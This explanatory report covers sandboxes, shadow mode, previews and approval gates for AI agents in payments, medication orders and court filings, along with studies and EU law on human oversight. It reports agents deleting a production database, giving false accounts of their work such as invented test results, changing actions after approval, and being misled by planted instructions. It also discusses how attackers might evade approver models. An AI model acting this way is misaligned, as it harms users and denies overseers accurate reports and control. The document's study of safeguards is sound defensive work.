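# Sandbox and preview modes for AI agents in finance, healthcare and law

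## What is a sandbox or preview of an AI agent's actions, and why use one?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. For example, an agent can send a letter that a chatbot could only draft. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety with more than 100 contributors, treats this ability to act directly on connected systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI.

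Some of those effects are hard to reverse, so organisations want to see them beforehand. A sandbox is an isolated copy or imitation of a working system, in which an agent's actions have no real consequences. A preview is a software display of what a proposed action would do, shown before the action takes effect. Engineers call the process that produces a preview a dry run.

### Three ordinary cases

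An accounts department might give an agent a supplier's invoice for 4,800 pounds. The agent looks up the supplier, then sends the bank's software a request to pay that amount into a particular account. Each request from an agent to outside software is a tool call. The lookup changes nothing, but the payment has a side effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as moving money, altering a record or sending a message.

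On a hospital ward, an agent reads a doctor's note and drafts a medication order with a drug, a dose and a schedule. The ordering software holds the draft at an approval gate, where an action waits until a person or another program allows or refuses it. The doctor sees a preview with the patient's name, the dose and the drugs the patient already takes. The pharmacy receives nothing until she signs and the software commits the order, which means making the previewed action take real effect.

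The last case is a law firm whose agent assembles court documents and submits them through the court's electronic filing system. Before letting it make a live filing, the firm could build a dummy filing system for the agent to submit to. Or it could have the agent prepare filings for this month's real cases while the usual staff prepare their own, and keep the agent's versions in a folder that nobody working on those cases opens. The second arrangement is called shadow mode, which means running a system on real, current cases while withholding its output from the people and systems that make the decisions. Doctors and medical researchers call it a silent trial.

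### Two questions that sort the methods

Is the case real or invented? And does the action take effect? The answers separate four methods that people often lump together as "testing".

| Method | Case | Does the action take effect? | With the supplier payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Invented, or copied from old records | No | The agent pays made-up invoices from a dummy bank account |
| Shadow mode | Real and current | No | The agent prepares today's payments; staff make their own without seeing its versions |
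| Preview with approval | Real and current | Only after approval | The agent proposes a payment and a clerk allows or refuses it |
| Limited live pilot | Real and current | Yes | The agent pays real invoices under 200 pounds from two suppliers |

The big advantage of invented cases is that the tester chooses them. A small firm might receive a fraudulent invoice with altered bank details only twice a year, so a month of shadow mode could easily miss it, but a tester can write fifty in an afternoon. Shadow mode supplies the real mix of work, including odd cases that no tester would have thought of. But it is a poor test of tasks with several steps, because the agent's actions aren't carried out. If a payment is never sent, the bank can't reject it, and testers can't see how the agent would have handled the rejection.

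Sandboxes and shadow mode produce information about an agent. An approval gate can also stop individual bad actions, and how many it stops depends on who or what is checking. The check can be automated, such as a rule that refuses any payment above 10,000 pounds. In a pilot, the agent acts within limits but without waiting for approval, so its mistakes have real effects, though with luck small ones.

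In practice, these modes can be hard to keep separate. If a clerk looks at the shadow output before making her own payment, the agent is already influencing the decision, and the firm has left shadow mode without noticing. How well a sandbox isolates an agent also depends on the permissions the agent is given. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give an example from software development. In July 2025 the coding agent Replit Agent deleted a production database, which holds the live data a working service depends on. They attribute the deletion to an over-broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. The people using it thought they were working in a sandbox (the table's top row), but the agent could change live data (the bottom row).

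### What makes an action high-stakes

When choosing among these methods, an action counts as high-stakes if nobody can undo it, it affects third parties, or a named professional is accountable for it. Each of the three example cases meets more than one of these conditions.

Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on timing. A clerk may be able to recall a payment until the recipient withdraws the money, and a doctor can cancel a medication order until a nurse gives the drug. The point of no return therefore often comes after the commit step, and the gap gives people a second chance to catch an error that the preview missed. Sending an email is technically trivial, but it leaves almost no gap, and no one can undo it once the wrong client has read the message.

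Third parties matter because they never agreed to take part in a trial of the agent. They include patients, opposing sides in lawsuits who have to respond to whatever the agent files, and suppliers who have wages to pay while their invoices go unpaid. A doctor who signs an order, or a lawyer whose name is on a filing, is responsible for it regardless of how it was written. An approval gate partly protects these professionals and partly exposes them, because it creates a record that they looked at the agent's work and approved it.

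### Why approval gates are so common

Agents in general commercial use already rely heavily on gates. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems, notably coding agents, as of April 2026. In 15, users approve or refuse individual operations while the agent works. In 16, users set boundaries, such as which folders or network addresses the agent can access, and in 14 they write rules for it. All 21 involve a human in at least one of these ways. None uses intent anchoring, the paper's term for software checking each action against the user's original request without human input.

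Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to vague instructions. Whether it's safe to "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" depends on how the user works, which the instruction doesn't state. Similarly, an instruction to pay this month's invoices might omit the finance director's ongoing dispute with one supplier. Another AI model reading the same instruction would also lack this information, but the person who gave the instruction can supply it.

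That is a decent argument for asking someone, but it doesn't establish that asking works. The paper treats the convergence of 21 systems as a natural experiment in favour of human approval, but nobody counted the bad actions that the approval gates stopped. Firms might choose approval because it is cheap to build, or because it shifts some of the blame to the user. The paper also harshly criticises current practice. A single coding task can set off dozens of approval requests, and users tire of them or click "always allow", which permanently widens the agent's permissions.

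### The regulatory sandbox is something else

Regulators use the word "sandbox" differently. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a regulator lets firms try a product under agreed conditions. The idea emerged in British financial-technology regulation in 2016, according to a history relayed in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes testing under official oversight in conditions as close to real ones as possible.

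A technical sandbox is meant to keep anything real from happening, whereas a regulatory sandbox may involve real customers and real money. A regulatory sandbox can host any of the four methods in the table, including a limited live pilot. A vendor who says that its payment agent "went through a sandbox" may mean a week of testing against a dummy bank or six months with paying customers under a regulator's supervision, so a buyer should ask which.

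Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Participation is voluntary for firms. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, which many pages still give. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2027. Under the amended article, a firm and the authority agree a plan, with safeguards, for a limited period before the product goes on the market. The plan may include supervised testing in real-world conditions. The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises. These include many AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group, so an agent that an AI laboratory builds on its own model could qualify.

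Spain was well ahead of the rest. Marcelin reports that its sandbox opened in 2025 and began with 12 high-risk systems. Marcelin also cites studies in which regulatory sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised investment in financial-technology firms. Both findings concern benefits to the market rather than the number of errors. The AI Act does not affect sandboxes that national regulators run under other laws, according to a clause reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*.

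### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the same Act requires human oversight, but only for high-risk systems (the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Providers, the firms that develop a system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

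Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This is a modest demand, because overseers who know about the bias may still give in to it after dozens of approvals, and the article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. It does not require a preview either. An approval gate is one obvious way to let people override an action, and may be the only useful way if the action cannot be reversed, but the choice of measure depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, and not for payments, drug orders or court filings.

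Two of the three example agents probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Among financial uses, the Act's recitals, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, single out systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, which doesn't include paying a supplier's invoice. The entry on justice, in the copy of the Act at Springlex, covers systems used by a judicial authority or on its behalf. That includes a judge's research assistant but doesn't seem to include a law firm's filing agent. Even a listed use can be exempt if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, as the law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* summarises. The Commission published draft guidelines on these rules in May 2026, so the boundaries may still change.

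The medication agent is the most likely to be classed as high-risk, through a separate route for products already covered by EU safety law. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) gives medical devices as an example of such products. An ordering agent would have to be a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device would have to require an outside assessment. Under the Omnibus, a component used solely for convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. A vendor would struggle to claim this exclusion for an agent that writes drug orders.

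None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and the work of courts, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by existing safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates will mostly be exempt until their design changes significantly. For medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it may limit Article 14 there.

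### Two claims to test

The first claim is that previews reduce errors. Testing it requires measuring the approval gate's catch rate and how often it makes false blocks. The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful proposed actions that the gate stops. A false block is a refusal of a correct and safe action. Neither measurement is enough alone, because a gate that refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless.

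The second is that previews mainly increase use. Bengio and colleagues report that uncertainty about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness has become a barrier to adoption, so anything that eases this uncertainty will tend to increase use, whether or not it lowers the error rate.

Both claims can be true at once, and a hypothetical example shows why that matters. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 of a firm's 3,000 monthly invoices and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. Clerks at the approval gate catch half of the errors, so 10 bad payments go out. Staff pay the other 2,000 invoices themselves and get 10 (0.5%) wrong, which brings the total to 20 bad payments. Reassured by the preview, the finance director hands the agent all 3,000 invoices. The agent now gets 60 wrong, the clerks still catch half, and 30 bad payments go out instead of 20. If staff had been getting 2% wrong, the same decision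 would have cut the total from 50 to 30.

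## How is a preview produced, and how accurate are the different kinds?

When an agent proposes an action, software previews it by computing its effects and showing them. A person or another program then approves or refuses the action. If it is approved, the software commits it and logs what happened. A preview's accuracy depends mainly on how the software computes the effects. The software can rely on the agent's own description, apply fixed checks, use a model to predict the result, run the action on a copy of the system, or enter it in the real system without releasing it.

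### From proposal to record

Letting the agent decide which tool calls go to a preview is risky. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave AI models short invented scenarios, such as tidying a folder or making a purchase. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it had to do the task than when it only had to judge a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear. A firm can avoid the problem if its payment software holds every payment call, whether or not the agent asks.

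*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) illustrates the later steps with a working agent that plans and runs experiments on a laboratory instrument. When the agent proposes a series of runs, the software first checks that the instrument can carry out the method, so an unworkable plan never reaches the queue. A panel then shows the scientist which samples the agent may touch, the objective, the maximum number of injections and the method. Nothing goes to the instrument until she approves. The plan's status then moves from draft to approved, executing and completed. If she denies it, it stays a draft, which the agent can revise and propose again.

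The user's one approval covers the whole series of runs. The software then checks each run against the approved limits without asking again. An accounts department could do the same by having a clerk approve "up to 40 payments from this list, no more than 96,000 pounds in all". That saves up to 39 clicks, but the clerk is approving only the limits and may never look at the individual payments.

The record should contain the exact call, the effects shown on the screen, the approver's name, the time and the actual result. Without the actual result, nobody can later check whether the preview was accurate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, also recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. A firm that discovers a forged invoice can then list the payments that relied on it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of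 software developers, also recommends previewing what an action will change and keeping a record that is easy to review. The study offers only a hypothesis that such previews lead to better decisions.

### The agent's own plan

Suppose an agent prepares a batch of 40 supplier payments worth 96,000 pounds. One supplier's latest invoice, for 6,200 pounds, lists a new bank account. The agent updates the supplier's record and adds the payment to the batch. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have altered the invoice. The clerk needs to see, at least, that the account is new.

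The easiest preview to produce is the agent's own description of what it is about to do. It might write, "I will pay 40 approved invoices, total 96,000 pounds." That would be accurate but unhelpful, because it leaves out the new account. The agent may have treated the account as a routine update and so had no reason to mention it.

Evidence from coding agents suggests that an agent's account of its own actions is often unreliable when things go wrong. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 68% of the reports that showed the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. These figures describe agents' behaviour after incidents bad enough for someone to report, so they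 don't measure how often ordinary plans are wrong. But a misunderstanding that causes a bad action will usually make the agent's description of that action wrong too. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the tilde is shorthand for that directory. Even an honest plan from that agent would have mentioned only deleting the file.

### Fixed checks on the call

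A program can instead compare the call with written rules. For example, it can check that the account number has the right number of digits, the supplier is on the approved list, no invoice appears twice, and the total is below 100,000 pounds. No AI is involved, and the same call always gets the same answer. The suspicious payment passes all four checks, but a fifth rule that compares each account with the one used for that supplier's previous payment would catch it. For a known type of fraud, a rule like this may well work better than any more elaborate method, but rules miss problems that nobody thought to write a rule for.

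Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well such checks work on shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 tools. About a fifth were valid, and Althoubi had broken the rest by adding a syntax error, naming a program that doesn't exist, or inventing an option. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under 3 milliseconds. The checks on syntax and on whether the program exists caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the check on options, because the checker built its list of valid options from incomplete help texts. When the checker did not flag the most ambiguous options, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it missed no additional errors.

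At those rates, most alarms would be false if errors were rare. Four-fifths of Althoubi's commands were invalid. If only 20 in every 1,000 were invalid, the same checker would catch about 19 of them and raise 98 false alarms. It also tests only whether a command is valid, not whether anyone wants it, so it could approve a payment to a fraudster.

Althoubi's second experiment examined how an action identifies its target. When edits to a program specified the lines to replace by number, and the file had since shifted by one line, 99.1% of files were corrupted with no error message. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never silently changed the wrong text, because they failed if the quoted text wasn't there. A similar choice arises in payment software. An instruction to "pay row 23" pays the wrong company if someone inserts a row above it, while "pay this supplier at this account" fails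 visibly if the supplier and account no longer match.

### A model's prediction of the effects

It is hard to write rules that describe what a complicated action will do, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In ToolEmu (2024), an early example, a language model simulates the tool. When the agent requests a transfer, the model writes the sort of reply a bank might send, so developers don't have to build a mock bank. This makes it easier to look for risky behaviour across many tools. But Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the emulated effect is the model's prediction, which may differ from what the underlying code does.

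Later simulators are better, but the basic problem remains. *Gecko* (2026) keeps track of earlier calls so that a simulated tool doesn't contradict itself. In its evaluation, an AI judge decided whether an agent had completed its task. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, a fairly modest loss, and 87.5% of failures with both. *MCP-Persona* (2026) found a larger gap between simulators. Its baseline returned generic error messages where the real service returned specific codes, while tools simulated in program code scored roughly three times as high for similarity to real responses. The difference in error messages would matter in a payment preview, because "payment failed" and "account closed" call for different actions.

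For the 40 payments, a model could predict that the bank will debit 96,000 pounds and that the supplier will receive 6,200. Given the supplier's old account number, it could also point out that the number had changed. Without it, the model can only guess whether the account is the same. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a project that trains models to predict the results of tool calls, states in its scoring instructions that the predicting model has no access to the real system's state. A plausible guess could do harm, because a clerk who reads "all payees match the records" may stop checking. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of predictive models, says more generally that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none.

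### A run on a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved state of a system that software can return to. The firm copies its accounting database, runs the batch on the copy and compares the copy before and after. The comparison, usually called a diff, would list 40 new payments, a ledger balance 96,000 pounds lower and one changed supplier record, with an account ending in 4417 replaced by one ending in 9052. The clerk needs to see the supplier change, and the diff would include it whether or not the agent treated it as important.

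However, the diff shows only what this run changes. If a colleague had typed in the new account last week, the snapshot would already include it, so the diff wouldn't show it. The copy doesn't include the bank, so the run can't show whether the bank will accept the payment. Copies also differ from live systems in less obvious ways.

### A staged write in the real system

The last option is to enter the action in the real system but hold it there. The bank's software applies its own checks and shows the batch as pending, and the clerk then releases or deletes it. For example, if the bank compares payees' names with those of the account holders, the clerk may see a mismatch for the account ending in 9052.

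Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for coding agents that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's files until the user commits them. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use many tools, allows a commit only if the action passes validation under the user's current wishes and permissions, its outside effects are still pending, and the software can restore the local data.

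Of the five methods, a staged write should be the most faithful, because the system that checks the change is the one that will make it. But a pending entry is a small change to the real system, which might reserve funds or send the supplier a notice. Some tools also have no pending state. None of the methods can confirm that the new account belongs to the supplier. The clerk has to check that by phoning the supplier on a number that was already on file.

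### What the Caper study found

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues ran something close to a direct comparison of these methods. They tested coding agents that issue shell commands, which are well suited to previews because it is hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. For instance, "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project's build file lists under "clean", so it might delete temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another.

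The Caper system intercepts each command the agent proposes. It saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace, disables the network and runs the command there while a tracing program logs what the command does. Caper then condenses the log, which is typically more than 60 kilobytes, into an effects report of about 1 kilobyte. The report lists changes to files, attempts to reach the network, output to the user, and reads of protected files, such as those holding passwords. A separate AI model, the approver, reads this report along with the user's request, the conversation and the command. If the approver accepts the command, Caper keeps the new state and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If the approver refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason. Approval usually takes about three seconds, roughly as long as the same model takes without a report.

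The first set of tasks, SABER, has 682 programming jobs in which the obvious way to fulfil a request causes harm, such as leaking a password or weakening a security control. Some contain instructions planted by an attacker, some make it easy for the agent to make a mistake, and others include a request that is dangerous given the state of the project. With Caper, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm, compared with between 14.8% and 21.2% for six other systems and 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. The best of the six was the permission checker built into the coding agent Claude Code, and Caper's lead over it is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

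This result calls for some caution. Wu and colleagues revised SABER's scoring rules to fix errors, although Caper also came first under the original rules (9.0%, against 16.0% or more). Also, some of the safety came from the agent completing fewer tasks. With Caper, it safely completed 48.6% of tasks, against 57.4% without approval, and it declined or paused to ask more often. Caper refused at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks, so it can't be used to measure how many of those refusals were mistaken.

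The researchers built a second set of tasks, YoloFS-Ext. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, an innocent request asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a readable script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program, which is hard to read. Each task also has a safe version with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless. Any refusal to run the tool in a safe version is therefore a false block.

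| What the approver sees | Harmful outcomes | Safe completions | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | 17.6% | n/a |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| Caper without the content of file changes | 13.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |
| Weaker approver, conversation and command | 25.5% | 41.2% | 53.9% |
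| Weaker approver, plus observed effects | 33.3% | 44.1% | 4.9% |

Predicting effects appears safer than observing them, with a harm rate of 3.9% against 7.8%. But those rates represent only 4 and 8 tasks out of 102, and each system ran each task once, so the difference could easily be chance. Prediction led to false blocks on 63 tasks and observation on 1, a difference too large to be chance. The predicting model read the command and the files it referred to, but it couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver then refused every safe twin that used one. Some of prediction's low harm rate therefore came from blanket caution.

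Which method is better depends on how common hidden harm is. Half the tasks in this test were dangerous. If only 10 in 1,000 were, the measured rates imply that using predicted effects would lead to about 0.4 harmful outcomes and 612 false blocks, while using observed effects would lead to about 0.8 harmful outcomes and 10 false blocks. Few organisations would accept 600 extra false blocks to avoid about 0.4 harmful outcomes, unless the harm was catastrophic.

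With observed effects, the weaker approver's false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but its harm rate rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Much of its earlier protection seems to have come from refusing commands more or less indiscriminately. With the report, it approved more of the harmless commands but also more of the harmful ones. The rise in harm is only eight tasks, so it too may be partly chance, but there is no sign that better evidence made up for poor judgement.

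The level of detail in the report also mattered. When Wu and colleagues removed the content of file changes, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, entirely because of overwritten files. A list of files makes a deletion obvious, but it shows an overwrite only as a change in file size. For the supplier payments, a report without content would say "one supplier record changed" instead of "account ending 4417 replaced by 9052".

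More context was not always better. When the approver saw only the command and the effects report, without the user's request, only one dangerous task ended in harm and there were no false blocks. Perhaps the request made the tool appear authorised. But an approver usually needs the request, because deleting the same file may be what one user wants and disastrous for another.

Wu and colleagues also replaced Claude Code's built-in checker with Caper, keeping the same agent and approving model. On SABER, 10.0% of tasks then ended in harm, down from 14.8%. On YoloFS-Ext the drop was much larger, with 6.9% ending in harm instead of 62.7%. Because so little else changed, this is probably the cleanest evidence that observing the effects caused the improvement.

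All of this evidence comes from programming tasks. Caper disables the network because it can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, which limits its use for payments, since they happen almost entirely outside the workspace. Caper could show that a program tried to contact the bank and which files it had read first, but not what the bank would have done. The method suits changes to a firm's own ledger much better than the transfer itself, and it probably also suits drafting a drug order better than transmitting it.

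The approver was also a model rather than a person. Wang and colleagues argue that text planted to mislead an agent can also mislead the model guarding it, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that planted text could reach their approver through the effects report. Neither set of tasks includes an attacker who knows about Caper and adapts to it, for example by delaying the harm until after the observed run.

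### Acting first and undoing later

Some designers prefer to let the agent act and then check the result. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people often find it much easier to judge an outcome than proposed code. Their system therefore relies on undo. It can restore a database to an earlier state, or keep a local copy of an email before deleting it. It can also group actions and reverse them all if one fails.

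For irreversible actions, such as sending an email, Patil and colleagues propose damage confinement, or limiting in advance how much harm an action can do. A user might let an agent read emails but not send them. They suggest that someone might tolerate an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but not want it to deal with their bank. An accounts department could let an agent pay the 39 familiar accounts and cap any first payment to a new one at, say, 100 pounds.

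The Caper study included YoloFS as an example of checking after execution. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent a summary of the changes and lets it undo them. On YoloFS-Ext, 35.3% of dangerous tasks still ended in harm, more than four times Caper's rate. Undo usually worked when the agent noticed the problem. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 tasks in which it reversed nothing.

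On SABER, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, slightly more than the 19.7% with no approval. Wu and colleagues blame leaked credentials, which can't be taken back. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the YoloFS runs also used different agent software. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because a person is meant to review the accumulated changes before they become permanent, and the researchers scored the state before that review. YoloFS did better in Zhong and colleagues' own test, where agents noticed and reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, and the user could still have rejected the changes in the other 3.

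In business systems, undo is often a second action that tries to make up for the first. For example, the firm asks the recipient's bank to return the money, or the lawyer files a correction. *Cordon* offers true rollback only for local data. Once an effect has left the local system, the software can only record it or compensate for it. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism. In Zhong and colleagues' reports of misused files, 40% of the damage with a known outcome could not be recovered.

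### When the data change before the commit

An accurate preview can still lead to a bad action if circumstances change before the action is carried out. Say a company has 50,000 pounds in its account and an agent proposes a payment of 40,000. The preview correctly shows that 10,000 will remain, and the finance director approves it. Before the software commits the payment, another debit of 15,000 reduces the balance to 35,000. The payment then overdraws the account by 5,000, even though neither the agent nor the director made a mistake.

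Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied it in AI agents, which often read something in one step and act on it several steps later, and built a set of 66 tasks to measure it. Its remedies included rewording prompts, monitoring the data for changes, and merging the check and the action into a single tool. Together they reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, according to a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*.

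Checks at the moment of commit can do better, depending on what they check. A version check gives each record a number that goes up whenever the record changes, and stops the commit if the number has changed since the preview. It would have stopped the overdraft, but it would also have stopped the payment if a customer had just paid in 200 pounds. A condition check tests the facts that make the action safe, here that the balance is at least 40,000. It stops the payment if the balance is 35,000 and allows it if the balance is 50,200.

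*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a real database, using 16 operations such as deleting a file or granting a user access. In the toughest test, the researchers deliberately changed the data just before the write. With no check, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, but this figure depends on the mix of changes they chose and does not measure how often such collisions happen in a business. A separate check just before the write did no better, because the data changed between the check and the write. When the researchers left the timing to chance, at most 0.2% of writes with this separate check were unsafe, which is probably why the flaw can go unnoticed for a long time.

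Neither the version check nor the condition check allowed any unsafe writes in the situations the researchers had planned for. The version check blocked 80% of harmless changes, while the condition check blocked none. But the condition check missed all five additional hazards that its rules didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired in the meantime, while the version check caught three. A payment system could sensibly use both. Supplier records rarely change, and a change is alarming, so any new version should stop the payment. Balances change all day, so the condition check suits them better.

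The software has to read the version number for the check directly from the record. When Zheng and colleagues let the agent copy the number into its proposal instead, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The main cause was Phi-4-mini, one of three small models in that test, which gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the write went through.

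The information in a refusal also affects whether an agent retries an unsafe write. When the software reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agent attempted the write again in 48.2% of cases. The rate was 1.6% when the software identified the failed condition and gave the current value.

### Tying the commit to the approval

These checks protect the data, but the software must also commit the same action that the person saw. Some agents plan again after approval, so the committed steps can differ from the preview. If an agent repeats each step of a 20-step plan with probability 0.98, and the steps are independent, it has about a 67% chance of repeating the whole plan (0.98^20). At 0.99 per step, the chance is about 82%.

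Some differences are harmless. Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" to agents that had asked a simple permission question, and 117 of 120 then made the call. Across all the follow-ups that allowed an exact comparison, only 56 of 122 calls matched the intended wording. Human reviewers audited 40 of the calls and judged them all equivalent. That is reassuring about the agents' intentions, but software can't easily distinguish a harmless rewording from a changed account number. It is simpler to freeze the exact calls at the preview and commit those, so the agent can't rewrite them.

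To enforce this, the software can issue a token when someone approves an action. The token is a piece of data that works only for that exact action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) ties approval of a ticket change to the ticket's number and version, the approval's own number, the type of operation and a digest of the content. A digest is a short code computed from the content, and in practice any change to the content, even to one digit of an account number, produces a different code.

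The software must check these details together. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a payment, and someone then edits the payment, creating version 8. Software that checks the approval and the version separately finds nothing wrong, because approval 3 is still live and version 8 is current, even though approval 3 was for version 7. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates a similar failure with live models, though in a single run. One session queued a change to a file for approval, and another session then updated the file. When the approval came through, the software checked the user, the file's location, the type of operation and the permission, but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer content under an approval that nobody had withdrawn.

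An expiry time limits how long an approval can wait. It won't catch every change, because a debit can arrive two minutes after the director approves. But it helps with changes that no rule covers, such as a supplier disputing the invoice by phone. People also need a way to withdraw an approval early. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, checks for withdrawn approvals and compares the live system with its state at approval before it acts.

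The software can still commit the same action twice. If a bank makes a payment but its reply gets lost, an agent may reasonably try again. *Always-On Agents* lists duplicated effects after a restart among the typical failures of long-running agents. The standard protection is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the agent repeats a request. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), software that receives a key it has already received returns the first result instead of acting again. The software computes the key from selected parts of the request and stores it for 24 hours by default.

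Both settings need care with payments. If the key covers only the supplier and the amount, a second genuine invoice for the same sum on the same day will never be paid, even though the agent receives a message that it has been. Adding the invoice number to the key fixes that. If the bank's reply gets lost on Friday afternoon and the agent tries again on Monday, the key will have expired and the supplier will be paid twice.

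## How do financial firms test and preview agent actions?

Financial firms had most of the tools for testing and previewing agent actions before agents existed. Developers tested payment software against dummy banks, traders tried strategies with imaginary money, and accounts departments had one employee prepare a payment and another release it. A firm can now put an agent in place of the software, the trading strategy or the employee who prepares payments. But these tools were designed for predictable programs and human staff, so some suit agents better than others.

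### Dummy banks and old invoices

Banks and payment companies commonly give developers a test environment that accepts the same requests as the live service but moves no money. It has its own credentials, the keys or passwords that identify a program to the service. These separate credentials are probably the most important part of the arrangement, because an agent that holds only test credentials can't pay anyone, even if it misunderstands its task. If the agent instead had live credentials and an instruction to "use test mode", it could make a real payment with one wrong tool call.

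The bank's replies are simulated too. A test service typically recognises special card or account numbers, each tied to a fixed result. One number makes a payment succeed, another makes it fail for lack of funds, and a third produces no reply. A tester can use the third to check whether an agent pays a supplier twice when the bank's reply goes missing. Because the tester picks the result, these tests can show how an agent handles a rejected payment, but not how many of its payments a real bank would reject.

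Replay uses real past cases instead. For example, the firm might give the agent last year's 12,000 invoices and compare its proposals with what the staff did. This might take a day, whereas shadow mode would need a year to cover as many. Preparing the records is fiddly because the agent must see them as they stood when each invoice arrived. If the supplier file contains a later note saying "fraud, do not pay", the agent will seem much more accurate than it is. Where the agent and the staff disagree, someone has to find out which was right.

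The firm must also decide what score is good enough. When the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, consulted on testing AI in live markets, respondents asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or whether a firm needed 95%. On 12,000 invoices, 90% accuracy means 1,200 errors and 95% means 600. They also asked whether an AI system should match human staff or clearly outperform them. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports these questions without answering them. It also reports a concern about relying too much on historical data, which applies directly to replay because last year's invoices don't include types of fraud that have appeared since.

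### One payment from proposal to settlement

In the earlier example, a supplier's latest invoice, for 6,200 pounds, lists a new bank account. The table shows how the payment moves through a typical company's systems.

| Stage | What happens | What can still stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent asks the accounting software to pay the invoice | A fixed rule, such as one that flags a changed account |
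| Preparation | The software enters the payment at the bank as pending | Anyone with access can delete the entry |
| Release | An authorised employee looks at the preview and signs | The employee refuses |
| Bank's checks | The bank looks for sufficient funds and signs of fraud | The bank rejects or holds the payment |
| Transmission | The bank sends the payment through a payment network | Withdrawal, if the network is slow enough |
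| Receipt and settlement | The recipient gets the money and the two banks settle up | Nothing; the firm can only ask for the money back |

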